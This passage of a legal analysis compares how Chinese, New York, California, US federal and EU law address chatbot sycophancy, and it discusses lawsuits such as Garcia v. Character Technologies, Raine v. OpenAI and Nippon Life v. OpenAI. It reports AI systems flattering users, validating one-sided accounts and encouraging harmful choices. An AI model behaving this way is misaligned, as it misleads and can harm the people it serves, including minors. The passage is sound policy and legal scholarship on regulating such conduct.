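Another country could adopt the duties in Articles 16, 17 and 24 of the Recommendation Provisions to disclose, offer controls and file an algorithm, without adopting the value clauses in Articles 6 and 11. American courts have protected platforms' editorial choices as speech, so they might reject such clauses anyway.

For factual questions, the provider would report how often its model abandons a right answer under pressure. For family quarrels, it would publish how the model should treat one-sided accounts, and an inspector would check whether the model does so. For political questions, the provider might promise that the model will present the main arguments without a verdict, or give an opinion and explain it. The inspector would not have to decide who is right in the quarrel or which political position is correct. But a provider could comply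 by disclosing that its chatbot always takes the user's side, so disclosure also needs minimum requirements for accuracy on checkable questions and consistency on the rest.

Procedures can also be used to control content. Article 24 requires filing only from services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people, and Pan and Xu describe filing and security assessments as part of the system that restricts political answers. A government that copied the register and let officials reject models at their discretion would gain similar power, even if its law never mentioned values. It would be safer to make filing a notification that officials must accept if the documents are complete, and to let providers go to an independent court to challenge any order to change a model.

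## How do laws outside China deal with sycophancy?

From 1 January 2027, New York will forbid chatbots to flatter children. The ban does not define flattery, but it covers ordinary assistants such as ChatGPT, which China's rule on excessive catering mostly leaves out. California has also passed a child safety law, whose June 2026 version barred "excessively sycophantic" answers. For adults, American law relies mainly on notices, consumer protection cases and lawsuits after someone has been harmed, and no court appears to have ruled that excessive agreement makes a chatbot defective. The European Union's ban on manipulative AI applies to flattery only if it distorts a decision and causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm.

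### The companion laws of 2025

New York's first law on AI companions took effect in November 2025. *我们还是理性人吗？* ("Are we still rational actors?") (Xin et al., 2026) describes its two main duties. Operators must tell users that they are not talking to a human, both at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours after that. Operators must also have a procedure for recognising suicidal thoughts and referring people to crisis services. Only the state's attorney general can sue over a breach.

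California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), in force since January 2026, requires operators to disclose that a chatbot is not human only where a reasonable person might mistake it for one. If operators know a user is a minor, they must also take measures against sexually explicit material and remind the user every three hours to take a break. They must publish their suicide prevention procedure and, from July 2027, report each year how often they referred users to crisis services. Anyone injured by a breach can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

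Neither law mentions sycophancy. Under either law, a chatbot can agree with everything a user says about her brother, as long as it reminds her that it is not human. Similar notices had no detectable effect in the experiment on sycophantic advice described earlier.

An early version of California's bill went further. According to an analysis for the state legislature, it would have stopped chatbots from rewarding users at unpredictable intervals or encouraging them to use the service more. Xin writes that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected that the evidence of addiction was too weak to justify the clause. Legislators removed the clause, along with a requirement for independent audits that business groups had opposed.

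Other states followed with similar laws. Twelve states had enacted one by mid-2026, according to MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026).

### New York bans flattery of children

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed a much stricter law on 28 October 2026, as LaCasse reports in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*. The text, New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026), lists twelve "unsafe" features, including generating outputs that "engage in flattery or sycophancy with the user". The attorney general does not have to show that the flattery was excessive, false or harmful.

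The first version, New York State Senate's *S. 9051* (2026), barred flattery only when a chatbot put it above the user's safety. It also let injured people sue. If a chatbot had encouraged someone to harm themselves, the court would have presumed that it contributed to the injury unless the company proved otherwise. The final version bans all flattery of minors but leaves enforcement to the attorney general, who can seek up to $25,000 per violation. The attorney general can also issue regulations, which would be the obvious place to define flattery.

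The law covers any generative AI system that gives ongoing, adaptive responses in ordinary language, including general chatbots. Research and technical tools are exempt only if they cannot respond on other topics. The Business Council, a New York business group, objected in its memo on an earlier version, *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*, that the bill would cover educational and general-purpose tools. Much of this objection still applies because the final exemption is narrow.

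The age rule may also affect some adults, because a company can offer the banned features only to users whose age it has checked by an approved method. The company can either check everyone's age or make its chatbot less flattering for anyone who has not passed a check.

Enforcement will be difficult without a definition. If a chatbot replies "Excellent work" when a 12-year-old solves a hard problem, the praise may be deserved, but the law does not distinguish deserved praise from flattery. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a policy group, makes a similar point in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026), saying it is unclear where ordinary responsiveness ends and prohibited behaviour begins. The law also bans answers framed as the chatbot's personal opinions, which makes honest disagreement slightly harder to phrase. For example, a chatbot may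 tell a boy that his essay has no argument, but perhaps may not say "I think your essay has no argument".

Another item bars chatbots from using personal matters that a minor mentioned more than twelve hours earlier or in a previous session. This may reduce sycophancy more than the ban on flattery does, because stored notes about users made several models more sycophantic in the tests described earlier, and an inspector can check for such notes much more easily than for flattery.

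### California's definition

California's governor signed Senate Bill 1119 on 10 September 2026. Xinhua's *California tightens child safety rules for social media, AI chatbots* (2026) explains that its popular name, "Adam's Law", refers to Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide after interacting with ChatGPT. An analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 1119* (2026), sets out the version of 25 June, which legislators could still amend before the signing. It defined two terms:

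- "Sycophantic" means validating a user's preferences or desires "for the primary purpose or effect of optimizing engagement".
- "Excessively sycophantic" means sycophantic enough to be likely to substantially impair the user's autonomy, decision-making or choice.

Operators would have to take measures that prevent excessively sycophantic answers to children. Suppose a 15-year-old tells a companion chatbot that he wants to leave school and trade cryptocurrency, and it praises his courage. An enforcer would have to show that the purpose or main effect of the praise was to keep him talking, and that it was likely to impair his choice. The company's own experiments could help if they compared how often users returned to more and less agreeable versions of the chatbot.

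This definition is clearer than New York's but leaves gaps. If a model learned to agree from paid raters rather than engagement data, the enforcer would have to rely on the effect. The definition covers validation of "preferences or desires" but does not mention beliefs, so a chatbot that agrees that Sydney is the capital of Australia would probably not breach it. Unlike the definition by Li, Barry and colleagues, it does not depend on whether the answer became less sound.

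The June version added duties that are easier to check than this rule. Operators would have to delete a child's conversations within 48 hours unless a parent agreed to longer storage. Independent auditors would examine each operator every year, under rules that the attorney general would have to write by January 2028. The audit reports would stay confidential, though researchers could apply for anonymised data. Prosecutors could seek up to $5,000 per child for each negligent violation and $15,000 for each intentional one. Children who suffered actual harm, or their parents, could also sue.

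### Attorneys general and consumer protection law

American states can also act against sycophancy under consumer protection laws that do not mention it. In December 2025, 42 attorneys general wrote to AI companies demanding safeguards against "sycophantic and delusional outputs" and warning of civil and criminal liability, according to Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots*. They called such outputs "dark patterns", a term for designs that manipulate people into choices they would not otherwise make. The letter did not create any legal duty.

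In June 2026 New York's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI for a coalition of 42 states, asking about sycophancy among other things, as Harvey (2026) reports in *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing*. Earlier that month, Florida had become the first state to sue the company. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* lists the state's claims, including deceptive practices, negligence and strict liability.

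On 14 October eight more states sued OpenAI, each in its own courts. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that the states accuse OpenAI of designing ChatGPT to be overly agreeable so that people would trust it and use it for longer, and of misleading consumers about its safety. According to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), OpenAI replied that it has protections for different age groups, including parental controls and break reminders, and wants industry-wide policies.

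Consumer protection law applies to adults and to ordinary assistants, so it covers many conversations that rules for companion chatbots do not. But a deception claim depends on what the company told the public. If OpenAI said prominently that ChatGPT tends to take the user's side, the claim would be weaker even if ChatGPT's answers stayed the same.

A federal case would face a similar difficulty. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans unfair and deceptive practices. In July 2026 the commission proposed a policy statement under which a company could be deceiving consumers if it secretly steers a model towards goals they did not ask for. *Designed to Agree*, a Stanford Law School commentary on sycophancy and legal advice, argues that training a model to prolong conversations could qualify, although the statement does not mention sycophancy. The commission would still have to prove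 a misleading statement or omission that mattered to a reasonable consumer.

The proposed statement mainly targets state laws that the commission thinks push developers to alter accurate answers. A well-designed rule against sycophancy should make answers more accurate. New York's rule is more open to this criticism, because a cautious company might also remove accurate praise.

### Sycophancy as a product defect

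Under American product liability law, a manufacturer can owe damages when a defective design injures someone. *Garcia v. Character Technologies* tested whether this applies to a chatbot. Megan Garcia sued the maker of the companion app Character.AI, its founders and Google after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide in February 2024. According to Xin and colleagues, the defects alleged in the complaint included a typing indicator, human-sounding pauses and voices, and characters that insisted they were real people. Garcia also alleged that the chatbot's seemingly empathetic replies reinforced her son's despair.

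The company argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output as free speech. On 21 May 2025 the federal judge Anne Conway let the product liability claims proceed. She was not prepared to hold that the output was speech, because the defendants had not explained why words assembled by a language model should count as speech.

The ruling only allowed the case to continue, and in January 2026 the parties settled it along with four related cases. No court decided whether the design was defective or had caused the death, and a settlement does not bind other courts. Xin and colleagues therefore overstate the result when they regard the case as the first in which a court formally rejected this defence and a company accepted real responsibility.

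Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI in San Francisco in August 2025. Their case, *Raine v. OpenAI*, concerns a general chatbot, so the outcome could affect far more products. The parents allege that OpenAI shortened its safety testing to release GPT-4o sooner and tested the model with single questions that could not reveal dangers in long conversations. They also allege that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of their son's messages for self-harm content but did not intervene. OpenAI replied that he had bypassed its safeguards, broken its terms of use and been suicidal for years before using ChatGPT. The case had not reached trial by July 2026. Since much of the complaint concerns missed warning signs, the parents could win without the court deciding whether a chatbot's tendency to agree with users is a defect.

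Flattery can also harm someone other than the user. The Stanford commentary describes *Nippon Life v. OpenAI*, which an insurer filed in Illinois. Graciela Dela Torre had settled a disability claim against the insurer and later wanted to reopen it. When her lawyer refused, she showed his letter to ChatGPT and asked whether he was gaslighting her. According to the insurer's complaint, ChatGPT said yes and then helped her produce dozens of court filings. The insurer accuses OpenAI of practising law without a licence, a claim that doesn't require proof of flattery, but the commentary argues that the court should treat sycophancy as a product defect.

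The commentary proposes proving that defect with a version of the consistency tests described earlier. A tester has the chatbot assess the same letter with and without a hint at the hoped-for answer, and again after changing a fact that should matter, such as whether Dela Torre signed the settlement. A court could use the results as evidence about the design, but the claimant would still have to prove that the defect caused the injury.

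A remedy may be just as hard to design. An order not to flatter users would be unworkable without a standard for measuring compliance, and a judge probably could not write one, according to the commentary. Georgetown Law suggests other remedies, such as recalling a dangerously sycophantic model or notifying the people who received its harmful answers.

### What European law covers

The European Union's AI Act has banned certain manipulative systems since February 2025. Article 5(1)(a) covers subliminal techniques and "purposefully manipulative or deceptive" ones. An authority must also show three things:

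1. The technique has the aim or effect of seriously distorting people's behaviour by impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
2. It leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made.
3. The decision causes significant harm to them or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

The Leaflet's *Understanding Sycophantic AI systems*, an Indian legal commentary, suggests that the article might cover models that cater to people's preferences. It would probably cover a deliberate scheme to flatter lonely people into spending their savings. It is harder to apply to flattery that a model learned by accident in preference training. The Act can cover a technique even if nobody intended it to distort behaviour or cause harm, but the technique itself must still be "purposefully" manipulative. A company could argue that it never chose sycophancy and had tried to reduce it.

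The harm requirement excludes most everyday cases. If a chatbot takes a woman's side in a quarrel with her brother and she does not speak to him for a month, few authorities would call the harm significant. Article 5(1)(b) bans exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation, but it also requires significant harm. Fines for breaches can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, far above the Chinese maximum of 200,000 yuan for excessive catering.

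Newer consumer rules may help in some cases. A revised EU directive on product liability, which applies to products sold after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product and covers medically recognised psychological injury. If technical complexity makes a defect excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume the defect once the claimant shows that it is likely. The European Commission has also been preparing a Digital Fairness Act on manipulative and addictive design, but it is not yet law. Unless the act covers sycophantic agreement itself, it will not cover chatbots that flatter people without making them dependent.

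### Does American law only provide procedures?

Xin's case for building social values into AI companions comes from a comparison with American law that Xin wrote before the statutes of autumn 2026. In Xin's account, American law offers mainly procedural safeguards, on the assumption that users can decide for themselves once they know they are talking to a machine. It intervenes only in extreme cases such as suicide and otherwise leaves victims to sue. As evidence, Xin notes that New York's law did not restrict sycophantic design and that California dropped its clause on addiction.

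Xin's description was fair for the 2025 laws, but it no longer fits the rules for children. New York now prohibits flattery itself, and California has brought back the independent audits it had dropped. The description still holds for adults, who get little from the 2025 laws beyond notices and crisis referrals.

Xin also compares American laws in force with a Chinese draft, which was stricter in some respects than the final measures. Both countries now have prohibitions on flattery, but neither is known to have enforced them.

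Free speech protection is a more lasting difference. Xin notes that American courts have treated both platforms' editorial choices and computer code as protected speech, which makes it harder to regulate how a product works. New York's ban restricts what a chatbot may write, so companies may well challenge it. Conway's ruling leaves both sides room to argue.

### The legal routes compared

| Route | Names sycophancy? | Acts before or after harm? | What must the enforcer or claimant prove? | Covers ordinary assistants? |
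|---|---|---|---|---|
| China's Anthropomorphic AI Measures | Yes, as excessive catering | Before, but the required assessment need not test for it | Catering and, on the most natural reading, harm to relationships | Mostly no |
| California's SB 243 | No | Before, through notices and crisis procedures | A breach and an injury | Yes, if they can meet social needs and sustain a relationship |
| California's SB 1119 (June version) | Yes, with a definition | Before, through safeguards and audits | Validation linked to engagement and likely to impair a child's choice; private claims also need actual harm | Same as SB 243 |
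| New York's 2026 law | Yes, without a definition | Before | Flattery of a minor, or of someone whose age the company has not checked | Yes |
| American consumer protection law | No | Usually after | For deception, a misleading statement or omission that matters to consumers | Yes |
| American product liability law | No | After | A defective design that caused an injury | Yes, if the court treats them as products |
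| Article 5 of the EU's AI Act | No | Either | A manipulative technique, a distorted decision, and actual or likely significant harm | Yes |

California and New York define companions more broadly than China does. California's definition depends on what a chatbot is capable of, and New York's depends only on whether it holds an ongoing conversation, so a company could not avoid either law just by moving its romantic characters to a separate app.

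Laws that require less proof of harm can stop more flattery, but may also punish harmless praise. Suppose a 16-year-old girl tells an ordinary chatbot that her best friend has betrayed her, the chatbot agrees without asking what happened, and she ends the friendship. New York could act on the conversation alone. California would need evidence about engagement and her ability to choose. The Chinese measures would probably not apply, because the chatbot is not a companion. She also has no injury that would support a product liability claim. If she were 26 and had proved her age, New York's ban would not protect her.
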